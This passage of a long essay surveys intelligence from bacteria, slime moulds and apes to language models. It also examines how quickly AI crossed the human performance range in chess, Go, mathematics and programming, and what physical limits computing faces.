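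Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) report in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* that the bacterium, in a gradient about a centimetre long, gains roughly 0.01 bits a second about whether conditions are improving. At that rate, it takes 100 seconds to gather one bit, enough to answer a single evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The molecules that reach its surface carry about 100 times as much information, but noise in the cell's own chemistry obscures most of it. Yet the cell climbs the gradient almost as fast as is possible with so little information. Its performance is therefore close to the maximum for the information it extracts, but far from the maximum for the information that reaches it. Chollet's suggestion that people learn at close to optimal efficiency needs the same clarification.

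The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei and no neurons, and it can grow to 900 square centimetres. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes the experiment that made it famous, which Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues published in 2000. They spread the organism through a maze with two food sources. It withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes until one tube remained, along the shortest path. The researchers thought this showed that cellular material can have "a primitive intelligence".

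Fluid flow explains the result. The cell pulses rhythmically, and faster near food, which drives fluid through its network of tubes. Tubes that carry more fluid thicken and the others decay. If two equally thick tubes join the same points and one is twice as long, the shorter one carries twice as much fluid. It then thickens, which lowers its resistance, so it carries an even larger share. No part of the organism needs to know the layout of the maze. The slime mould also found the shortest route through a more complicated maze within 12 hours. *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* points out that Argentine ants solved the same maze by laying scent trails.

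Some slime-mould maze results are less impressive than others. In one maze, the food was at the centre and its scent spread along the corridors, so the organism only had to follow the scent. Reid also notes that nobody had given a slime mould the same maze twice, so the maze experiments show navigation but not learning. Other experiments suggest a kind of memory outside the body. The organism usually avoids its own slime trail, which helps it escape from a U-shaped trap between it and a source of sugar. When experimenters covered the whole surface with slime beforehand, so that a new trail no longer stood out, far fewer slime moulds escaped.

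### From 302 neurons to a chimpanzee

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped nearly all the connections between them. In 2005 Yun Zhang, Hang Lu and Cornelia Bargmann showed that the worm can learn from illness. After feeding on a harmful bacterium for a few hours, worms avoided its smell, while worms without that experience did not. The bacterium *E. coli* also adjusts to its past, but only by comparing chemical concentrations over seconds.

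A honeybee has about a million neurons and can learn a rule that does not depend on any particular object. Martin Giurfa and colleagues (2001) trained bees to fly past a coloured sign into a Y-shaped maze, where they found sugar only if they chose the arm with the same colour. When striped patterns replaced the colours, the bees still mostly chose the arm that matched the sign. Other bees learned the rule with smells and applied it to colours. They could not have done this by associating sugar with one colour or smell, so they must have learned something about sameness.

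Clever acts are harder to interpret in crows. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported that Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, had bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. She did this in nine of ten trials, which suggested insight into how hooks work. In 2016, however, Christian Rutz and colleagues found that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have applied a habit of her species to a new material. Deutsch gives this kind of explanation for all clever animals. Even so, a habit that transfers from twigs to wire is more flexible than a fixed response.

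Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) compared young chimpanzees with children aged three and four. A demonstrator opened a puzzle box with a series of actions, some of them useless. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied the useless actions too. When it was transparent, so they could see which actions did nothing, they mostly left those out. The children copied everything in both cases. The chimpanzees were more efficient on this task, but the children's habit may be one reason people know so much more than chimpanzees do.

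### Intelligence as efficient search

These organisms solve such different problems that no ordinary test could include them all. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose to measure each system against random search on its own problem. They describe a problem by the states a system can be in, the moves it can make, the moves that are physically impossible, the value of each state and how far ahead the system can look. The measure is

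K = log₁₀(τ_blind ÷ τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the expected time or energy needed to reach the goal by random moves, and τ_agent is the expected amount the system itself needs, measured in the same unit. A system that does no better than chance has K = 0, and each extra point means the search is ten times as efficient.

One worked example is an amoeba that has to travel 100 micrometres, ten times its own length, to reach food. Amoebas that wander at random spread out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance, 10,000, by this rate gives 250 to 333 minutes, with a midpoint of about 17,500 seconds. An amoeba that follows a chemical gradient takes about 100 seconds. The random walk therefore takes about 175 times as long, and K, the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, is about 2.2. Another common formula for the random walk halves its time, but this lowers K by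 only 0.3.

Their other example gives a much less stable estimate. Barium chloride destroys the head of a certain flatworm, which over 37 days grows a new head that tolerates the chemical. About 2,700 of its genes differ in activity in the new head. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of them. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to pick ten genes from 2,700. If 100,000 cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worm took about 3.2 million seconds, which gives K ≈ 21. If tolerance needed only five genes, the same calculation would give K ≈ 8.6. The estimated advantage for the same behavior therefore differs by a factor of more than a trillion, depending on how many genes are assumed to matter.

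Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the random search it is measured against, and that observers define the problem spaces. They count it as a virtue that the formula makes researchers state their assumptions. That is useful when two systems face the same problem, but it does not make the flatworm's K of 21 comparable with the amoeba's 2.2. A high K also doesn't show that a process is a search at all. A stone falls to the ground much sooner than a randomly drifting particle would reach it, so its K would be high. Chis-Ciure and Levin can exclude the stone because their definition of intelligence requires a system to reach its goal despite unforeseen obstacles, and a stone that lands on a ledge stays there. But this makes the ability to get round obstacles the test of intelligence, and K measures only speed.

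Other critics doubt that chemotaxis counts as cognition. The philosopher Fred Adams argues that cognition needs internal states that mean something and can be true or false. Someone who feels a room getting warmer is also sensing that the air molecules are moving faster, but need not think about molecules. Thinking therefore involves concepts as well as signals, and Adams holds that bacteria have only signals. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, accepts that cognition must be about something but denies that it requires concepts. A baseball fielder can catch a ball by running in a way that keeps it steady in view, and cognitive scientists study this without supposing that the fielder calculates where it will land. Sims proposes degrees of "aboutness", based on how far into the future a system's internal states can guide its behaviour.

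*Are plants cognitive?* (2018) disputes another of Adams's claims, that plants and bacteria respond to the here and now in a hardwired way. *E. coli* is a mixed case, because its response depends on the past four seconds but the rule it follows is fixed. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* denies that there is a sharp line, and compares attempts to draw one with the law that makes people adults on their eighteenth birthday. But gradual change does not make the distinction useless, since an infant is not an adult. The evidence for associative learning in single-celled organisms is also disputed. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, who found that the experiments had clear limitations and that researchers could not always replicate them.

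Whether or not chemotaxis is cognition, the bacterium has some intelligence by Legg and Hutter's standard, which considers only success.

### Neurons and apes

Brain size alone does not explain why people can do so much more than larger-brained animals such as elephants. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup, in which the cell nuclei survive, and counting the neurons' nuclei in small samples. She and her colleagues found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is important for reasoning and planning. An African elephant's brain has about 257 billion, but only 5.6 billion are in its cortex. Nearly all the rest are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement.

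Estimates for the cortex of other great apes range from about six billion neurons in chimpanzees to nine billion in gorillas and orangutans. People have two or three times as many. Herculano-Houzel also found that the human brain has about the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of its size, so in this respect it is an enlarged primate brain. Primate brains pack neurons densely; by her estimate, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh about 35 kilograms.

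Neuron counts in other animals complicate this explanation. Ravens have brains the size of a walnut but more than a billion neurons in the part that corresponds to the cortex, as many as some monkeys with much larger brains. This fits the idea that the number of neurons matters more than brain size. But a 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel disputes such high estimates for whales. If the estimates are right, the number of neurons in the cortex cannot by itself explain human abilities.

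In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre and were used to people. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a hidden reward after someone had moved it. The social tasks tested learning by watching, communicating and understanding what others see or intend. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

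| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tracking a reward that changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Judging by sound where a reward is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

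The children led only on the social tasks. If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by similar amounts on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from one another.

The social result depends heavily on one task, learning from a demonstration, which took only three trials but made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children would average about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees 49 per cent, so the gap would fall from 38 points to 20. Guessing also raised the scores on most physical tasks, which makes real differences look smaller. Herrmann and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people may have a general ability to understand hidden causes, including what other people are thinking, since the children did better at several tasks about causes.

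Herrmann and colleagues tested the children at two and a half, before schooling could affect the result. The human brain is still developing at that age, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so a general human advantage could appear later. The experiment is good evidence that social learning gives people an early lead, but it does little to rule out other advantages.

### Culture or better brains

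The American anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their power mainly to culture, the knowledge that groups accumulate over generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there and ate a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers ate large amounts of it without following all the local steps, grew weaker and died. They lacked knowledge that no individual could work out in time, though they were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha. The party's only survivor was living with the Yandruwandha when rescuers found him.

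Someone who follows such a recipe often does not know why each step matters, so it makes sense to copy even the steps that look useless. This helps explain the children's behaviour with the transparent box. Henrich also argues that large, connected groups keep more knowledge. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and he thinks its people later lost techniques such as making bone tools because they had too few skilled people to learn from. Other researchers dispute this account.

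A different view, held by Eliezer Yudkowsky among others, is that a modest change in brains made a large difference to what people can do. Yudkowsky argues that evolution produced people from apelike ancestors without an enormous increase in brain size or a long search for new designs. Access to culture is not enough by itself to produce human abilities. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Gua learned many household tasks as quickly as the boy did but never learned to speak. Chimpanzees' vocal tracts partly explain this, but later attempts to teach apes sign language also produced small vocabularies and little or no grammar.

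The two views can be combined, because a small improvement in copying can lead to a large increase in knowledge. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on a fraction p of everything it knows. The stock of techniques grows until losses match inventions, at 10 ÷ (1 − p). That is 20 techniques if p is 0.5, 100 if p is 0.9, and 1,000 if p is 0.99. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 makes each learner a tenth better at copying but gives the group ten times as many techniques. A modest change in brains could therefore have made people powerful mainly by making culture possible.

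Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up alone would develop few distinctively human skills, but if individual brains matter more, the child should still be much better than an ape at solving new problems. Nobody can ethically run this experiment, and the rare children who have grown up in isolation also suffered severe neglect.

### A ladder or a tree

Evolution branches, and abilities do not all increase along each branch. The ancestors of crows and apes separated more than 300 million years ago, and both lines produced flexible tool users with differently organised brains. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, probably because people have bred dogs to live with them.

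Some closely related species can still be ranked. In Herrmann and colleagues' tests, chimpanzees did significantly better than orangutans on four tasks and significantly worse on none. Children beat chimpanzees on nine tasks, lost on three and tied on four. An adult would presumably do at least as well as chimpanzees on nearly all of them. The test results agree with the rough ranking of primates in Deaner's survey. A single ranking is reasonable for some close relatives tested on similar problems, but not for bees, crows and apes together. The familiar line from a mouse through a chimpanzee to Einstein leaves out most branches of the evolutionary tree.

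Systems below the human level show that simple mechanisms can produce useful behaviour and that people are not the minimum, but they don't show how far above people the range extends. Similarly, a list of slow objects would not reveal that speed has a limit, or what it is. Animals are also a biased sample of possible intelligence, because brains need a great deal of energy, heads must fit through the birth canal, and evolution favours intelligence only when it helps an animal to reproduce. Engineers do not face the same limits, so the fact that no animal has surpassed people is weak evidence about what can be built.

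## How wide the human range is and how long machines take to cross it

In May 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay built around a diagram that shows intelligence as a horizontal line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein are marked near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. Yudkowsky wanted to correct the impression that the village idiot and Einstein stand at opposite ends of the scale, which he thought people have only because they socialize only with other people. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

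Yudkowsky argued that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between them. He therefore called the gap between them tiny "in the space of brain designs", and much smaller than the gap between the village idiot and a chimpanzee.

Many readers concluded that even if engineers need decades to build a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee, a machine should pass from the village idiot's level to Einstein's almost at once, because the two people have nearly the same design. Scott Alexander described this inference in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). In his example, an AI that reached the mouse level in 2020 and the chimpanzee level in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. The 2008 essay contains no prediction about how long AI would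 take.

The diagram has no units, so the distance between two points on it could mean how much more one mind achieves than another, how much work engineers or evolution would need to turn one into the other, or how many years machines take to get from the lower level to the higher one. Yudkowsky's evidence is about design. It supports a conclusion about performance only if similar brains must perform similarly, and a conclusion about time only if the years required depend mainly on the design.

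The assumption about performance is doubtful. If a modest change in brains made people much more capable than chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky himself believes, an even smaller difference might make one person much more capable than another.

### Differences in what people achieve

*The range of human intelligence*, by the research project AI Impacts, concludes that the human range is large compared with the space below it, and that on most tasks people's ability runs from complete inability to world-champion level. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. All of these people were good enough to enter the contest or get the job, so the whole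 population must vary more.

Other measurements make the range look narrow. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed widely used IQ tests, compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities measured in absolute units, such as running speed. The best were usually only two or three times as good as the worst.

Shockley's explanation reconciles the two findings. He thought that publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities, such as choosing a good problem and persisting with it, and that a researcher's output is proportional to the product of these abilities. Someone 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of the eight would produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. People with similar basic abilities can therefore differ widely in what they achieve.

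Few tasks allow a direct comparison between humans and other animals, but one experiment from the 1960s counted how many trials different subjects needed to learn to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. By this measure, the children were closer to the chimpanzees than to the best human learners. A single old experiment is weak evidence, though, and part of the gap among the humans comes from age.

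AI Impacts acknowledges that differences in people's output may come from learning, or from qualities other than intelligence. A world chess champion has usually practised for thousands of hours more than a casual player. The evidence therefore shows that people's performance varies widely, but not that their general ability varies as much.

### Forty years from amateur to champion

AI Impacts also estimated how long machines took to go from weak to world-best human performance. Chess has the best record because players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent against them. Beginners have ratings of about 800 and world champions about 2,800. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to rise from 1,300 to 2,800, or about 38 points a year. At that pace, the whole range from beginner to champion would take about 53 years,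 which agrees with AI Impacts' later estimate.

| Activity | Levels | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

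The figure for Go comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), which replaced an earlier estimate of about 25 years for most of the scale. The last two rows come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Grace (2015) wrote in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, a post on the chess record, that the common argument from brain size for a fast crossing does not work straightforwardly.

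Most of these examples are games, and AI Impacts warns that other tasks may be different. The crossing time also depends on where the range starts. Until September 2015 no program had beaten a professional Go player in an even game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Alexander once cited this as evidence for Yudkowsky's picture. But while programs went from the bottom of the professional range to the top in six months, they took 30 years to get there from beginner level.

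Researchers needed decades to design a Go program that could cross the whole human range in days. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind released in 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. It began with random moves and within three days could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

Progress in chess was slow partly because of the pace at which computers improved. Chess programs worked by looking ahead, and each additional move multiplied the number of positions to check, so steady gains in rating required exponential gains in speed. If crossing some human range takes a millionfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency), it takes 40 years when effective compute doubles every two years, but six years when it grows tenfold a year. The time a crossing takes therefore depends on how fast effective compute grows as well as how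 wide the range is.

### Why people with similar brains differ so much

AI Impacts explains variation in human intelligence by harmful mutations. Each generation acquires new ones, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so everyone carries some. Suppose people carry 100 slightly harmful mutations on average. By chance alone, most people would have between 80 and 120, and those with fewer would tend to think better, though everyone would still have the same basic design.

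An engineer would learn very little from this variation. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of brain-dead people, whose brains often have very similar architecture to those of healthy people. Nobody concludes that it would be easy to get from an AI at the level of a brain-dead person to one at the level of a living person. The similarity of human brains is therefore weak evidence that AI will cross the human range quickly, and the large differences between people are likewise weak evidence that it will cross slowly.

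Alexander found the crossing times convincing but thought that mutations left too much unexplained, because the gap in intelligence between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the gap between that person and Einstein. He considered several other explanations.

One explanation, which resembles LeCun's point about chess, is that brains suit some tasks much better than others. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a few operations a second. Likewise, the brain does very complicated calculations to catch a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Bad chess players may be using a slow, improvised substitute for a chess program, while good players may have found a way to use more of the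 brain's power. On this explanation, the human range should be narrow for tasks that suit the brain. Alexander objected that driving is such a task, yet in 2017 self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another explanation is that machines' abilities are uneven and average out within the human range. A self-driving car had faster reflexes than any person but handled ice badly. Alexander accepted this but was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often. A reader suggested that this happens because people hold contests against machines only where both sides have a chance of winning.

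Alexander's last explanation is that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong and the human range is enormous. He illustrates it with an invented "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gained four points a year would match the chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12 and a half, the average person after 25, and Einstein after 50. It would spend three-quarters of those 50 years within the human range. Brain size weakly supports this explanation. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while a chimpanzee's is between 275 and 500. The largest and smallest brains in the sample therefore differ by nearly as much as the smallest one and a large chimpanzee's.

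Alexander also saw a less comforting implication of this explanation. If evolution raised people so far above chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. Machines would then be slow to cross a wide human range only if engineers had not yet found that design.

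### Language models in mathematics

Language models provide a new test of how long machines take to cross the human range, because they are much more general than chess programs and have gone from school work to original research in some subjects. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* rated models on scales that can also be used to rate people. Wherever the comparison was possible, models overtook good students aged 13 to 14 during 2023 and 2024. Since 2024 or 2025, models have had the knowledge needed for most graduate-level questions.

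Mathematics has the clearest dated record. The human MATH and GSM8K scores below are those collected in General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, and the FrontierMath results are from He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*.

| Date | What AI did | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Google's Minerva solved about 50% of MATH, a set of school competition problems | A doctoral student in computer science solved 40% and a three-time olympiad gold medallist 90% |
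| March 2023 | GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems | Qualified adults solved 97% |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad | Silver medal, one point short of gold |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 solved about 95% of MATH | Above the gold medallist |
| July 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 on the olympiad | Gold medal, though some students scored 42 |
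| October 2025 | The best models solved about 10% of FrontierMath Tier 4 | Problems that a professional mathematician might work on |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Open since 1946 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable solved about 90% of FrontierMath Tier 4 | |

The two olympiad results differ in more than their seven-point gap. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), experts had to translate the 2024 problems into formal language, and the systems ran for days. In 2025 the model worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that every model still failed that year's hardest problem.

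How long machines took to cross the human range in mathematics depends on the measure. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) reports that models went from complete inability to a gold medal at the olympiad within two years. On FrontierMath Tier 4, they went from roughly zero in April 2025 to 90 per cent in little more than a year. Crossing the whole range took about four years, if it began with Minerva, which did better than a doctoral student in a subject other than mathematics, and ended when a model settled the unit distance conjecture, which no mathematician had settled in 80 years. That is a tenth of the time the crossing took in chess.

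The early entries also don't follow the order of difficulty. GPT-4 was still slightly below careful adults on school word problems nine months after an earlier model had beaten the doctoral student on much harder problems. Models did not improve along a single scale that ranks every person, so any start date for the crossing is partly arbitrary.

The end date is arbitrary too, because mathematicians do more than solve problems. In 2023, He and others proposed a test for mathematical discovery by AI, in which a machine must find, without human steering, a conjecture that is clear enough to state and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. As far as He knew, no major conjecture by AI had passed it. People posed the famous problems that models solved in 2026, and serious mathematicians wrote most of the successful prompts, so by this measure machines have not finished crossing the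 human range in mathematics.

### Language models in programming

Programming contests allow a precise comparison between machines and people, because thousands of people enter them and receive ratings. In OpenAI's own tests on Codeforces, a contest website, GPT-4 ranked in the bottom 5 per cent of competitors in March 2023. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was at the 11th percentile. o1 reached the 89th percentile later that year, and o3, announced in December, reached the 99.8th. At the world finals of the main university contest in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, and the best human team solved eleven.

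The whole crossing took two and a half years, but most of it happened in the seven months between GPT-4o and o3. Of all the examples, this comes closest to Yudkowsky's picture, in which models spend a long time near the bottom and then quickly pass nearly everyone. It also fits *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which reports that within 18 months models improved enough to match experts with doctorates on certain reasoning and programming tasks.

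Professional programming takes longer than a contest and involves large bodies of existing code. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a person would need. By the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. By February 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks that were long enough. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the March 2026 horizon at between a month and several years for software tasks whose results are easy to check, but much lower if the model has to succeed nearly every time.

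A longer time horizon means that a model has matched ordinary professionals on larger jobs, since a task rated at 12 hours is one that a professional can do in that time. It does not separate weak programmers from strong ones or show when a model passes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* compares models with people of different skill levels on long tasks in general, including software work. In August 2026 the best models were only just reaching the level of a skilled person without specialist training. Four of the ten runs of the analysis placed people much lower, in which case models would soon pass everyone. AI took well under three years to pass everyone in programming contests, but by this measure it is still partway through the human range on long practical work.

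The same lab had earlier tried to date a single crossing of the human range on technical and scientific tests, using one scale for people and models. The best models matched an average person (0.55 on the scale) in December 2022, a skilled generalist (1.54) in February 2024 and an expert (2.54) in May 2025. The lab forecast that they would match a top performer (4.53) in October 2027, just under five years after they matched an average person. On this scale, an expert is about as far above an average person as a top performer is above an expert.

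The lab got these dates by fitting a straight line, so they can't be used to tell whether progress slowed as models approached the top. It also based the level for a top performer on only two scores, those of the olympiad medallist and the best player at a test of recognising places in photographs. The lab warns that the tests leave out the ambiguity and long effort of real work. In 2025, professionals judged 1,320 realistic pieces of work from 44 occupations and rated the best model's output as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of cases.

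### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025, a user of X wrote that the diagram with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he pointed out that the crossing had taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, which is a little over five years, and that models had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He had also won one of the few clear bets his peers made against him on the question, apparently one with the researcher Paul Christiano on whether AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025.

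Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about what he had admitted. Some thought the diagram was the most obvious mistake he and his colleagues had made about AI, and saw a long-overdue retraction. Others were puzzled, because they had taken the diagram to show how much room there is above Einstein, and nothing language models had done counted against that. Yudkowsky then explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and was not conceding anything about the space above Einstein.

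The concession is therefore about calendar time. It still matters, because in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had expected a sudden local jump in AI capability, over weeks or hours instead of years or decades. That prediction was mainly about an AI that becomes able to improve itself, so slow progress by human engineers does not refute it. But many people had used the diagram to argue that almost no time would pass between a machine of ordinary human ability and one beyond any person, and for language models several years have passed.

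Defenders of the diagram can go further and deny that language models have ever been at the village idiot's level, because the models' abilities are too uneven for any single point on the line to fit them. They can argue that the crossing Yudkowsky had in mind would begin only when an AI learned and reasoned as generally as people do. Expertium's *Let's stop making intelligence scale graphs* asks people to stop drawing such diagrams altogether. If current models have no place on the line, they are not evidence for or against the diagram, which then predicts nothing until somebody builds an AI that learns and reasons that generally.

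### Whether models slow down at the human level

A popular explanation for why the crossing was slow is that language models learn by imitating people. The internet contains a huge amount of text by people of ordinary ability, so a model that learns to predict this text soon reaches roughly that level. Nobody can collect a similar amount of writing by people like Einstein, so further progress needs new research at every step and slows down. If this is right, the slow crossing was due to a particular training method and shows little about the width of the human range.

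A related proposal is that models make up for weak learning with vast knowledge. People need far fewer examples to master a new skill, but a model that has read far more than any person can still compete with them. Because performance rises slowly with added knowledge, a system that improves mainly by knowing more will take a long time to cross the human range. A system that improved by becoming a better learner might cross it much faster.

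The broad trends show no slowdown. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on its scale, and the study of 18 dimensions found almost straight trend lines. However, individual models' scores on the Rosetta Stone scale rose unevenly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months after GPT-4 and scored 0.21 higher. GPT-5 followed fourteen months later and scored another 0.84 higher. Progress was about four times as fast in the second period, although the comparison uses only three models and assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress.

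This pattern fits the imitation theory, with an important addition. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, companies began to train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. He lists this among the main reasons for the sudden improvement in mathematics. A model tries many solutions, a program checks them, and training reinforces whatever produced the correct ones. In mathematics the checker can be Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The model no longer needs an expert's example to copy, so the quality of human text does not limit it.

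Ease of checking would also explain why machines cross the human range much faster in some fields than in others. Contest programs and olympiad answers are easy to check, and models passed nearly everyone at them within two or three years. Long practical projects are harder to check, and in August 2026 models were still at the level of a skilled generalist. Nobody has an automatic way to check whether a mathematical conjecture is interesting, and AI has yet to produce a major one unaided. If models soon become as good at posing questions as at answering them, without a comparable way to check the results, this explanation will look much weaker.

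## How much room there is above the best humans

A chess program first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, and programs have kept improving since, so the best human play was far below the limit in chess. In general, a machine could be limited by the laws of physics, which leave by far the most room for improvement, by the difficulty of the mathematics, or by the task itself, since some tasks leave nothing to improve.

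### Physical limits on computing

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information takes energy. Erasing a bit of memory puts it in one fixed state, whichever of its two states it was in before. The memory becomes more orderly, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become more disorderly by at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum heat per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

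In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does. One of his methods multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often signals cross them and by the number of operations needed to imitate each signal. This gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at less than 10 per cent.

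If 10¹⁵ is right, Landauer's limit is about seven million times higher. The real margin is smaller, because one arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the margin would be about 7,000. But the limit applies only to erasure, and in 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping enough information to run backwards.

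Two other limits are much higher. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another. More energy shortens that time, and mc² is all the energy the mass contains. For a brain of 1.4 kilograms the limit is about 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on storage. The number of bits a sphere can hold is at most about 2.6 × 10⁴³ times its mass in kilograms times its radius in metres. For a brain with a radius of seven centimetres that is 2.5 × 10⁴² bits, whereas the brain's synapses probably store about 10¹⁵. No engineer will get near either limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd pointed out that a computer using all its mass as energy would resemble a thermonuclear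 explosion.

Present chips are less efficient than the brain, if Carlsmith's estimate is right. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so the brain does about 35 times as many operations per joule. Machines make up for this with size. A gigawatt, the supply of one very large data centre, would run about 1.4 million H100s if none of the power were used for cooling.

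Physics therefore gives no reason for machines to stop near the human level. But it does not show how much a machine could achieve with a million times more computation, because extra computing power makes some problems only slightly easier and leaves others impossible.

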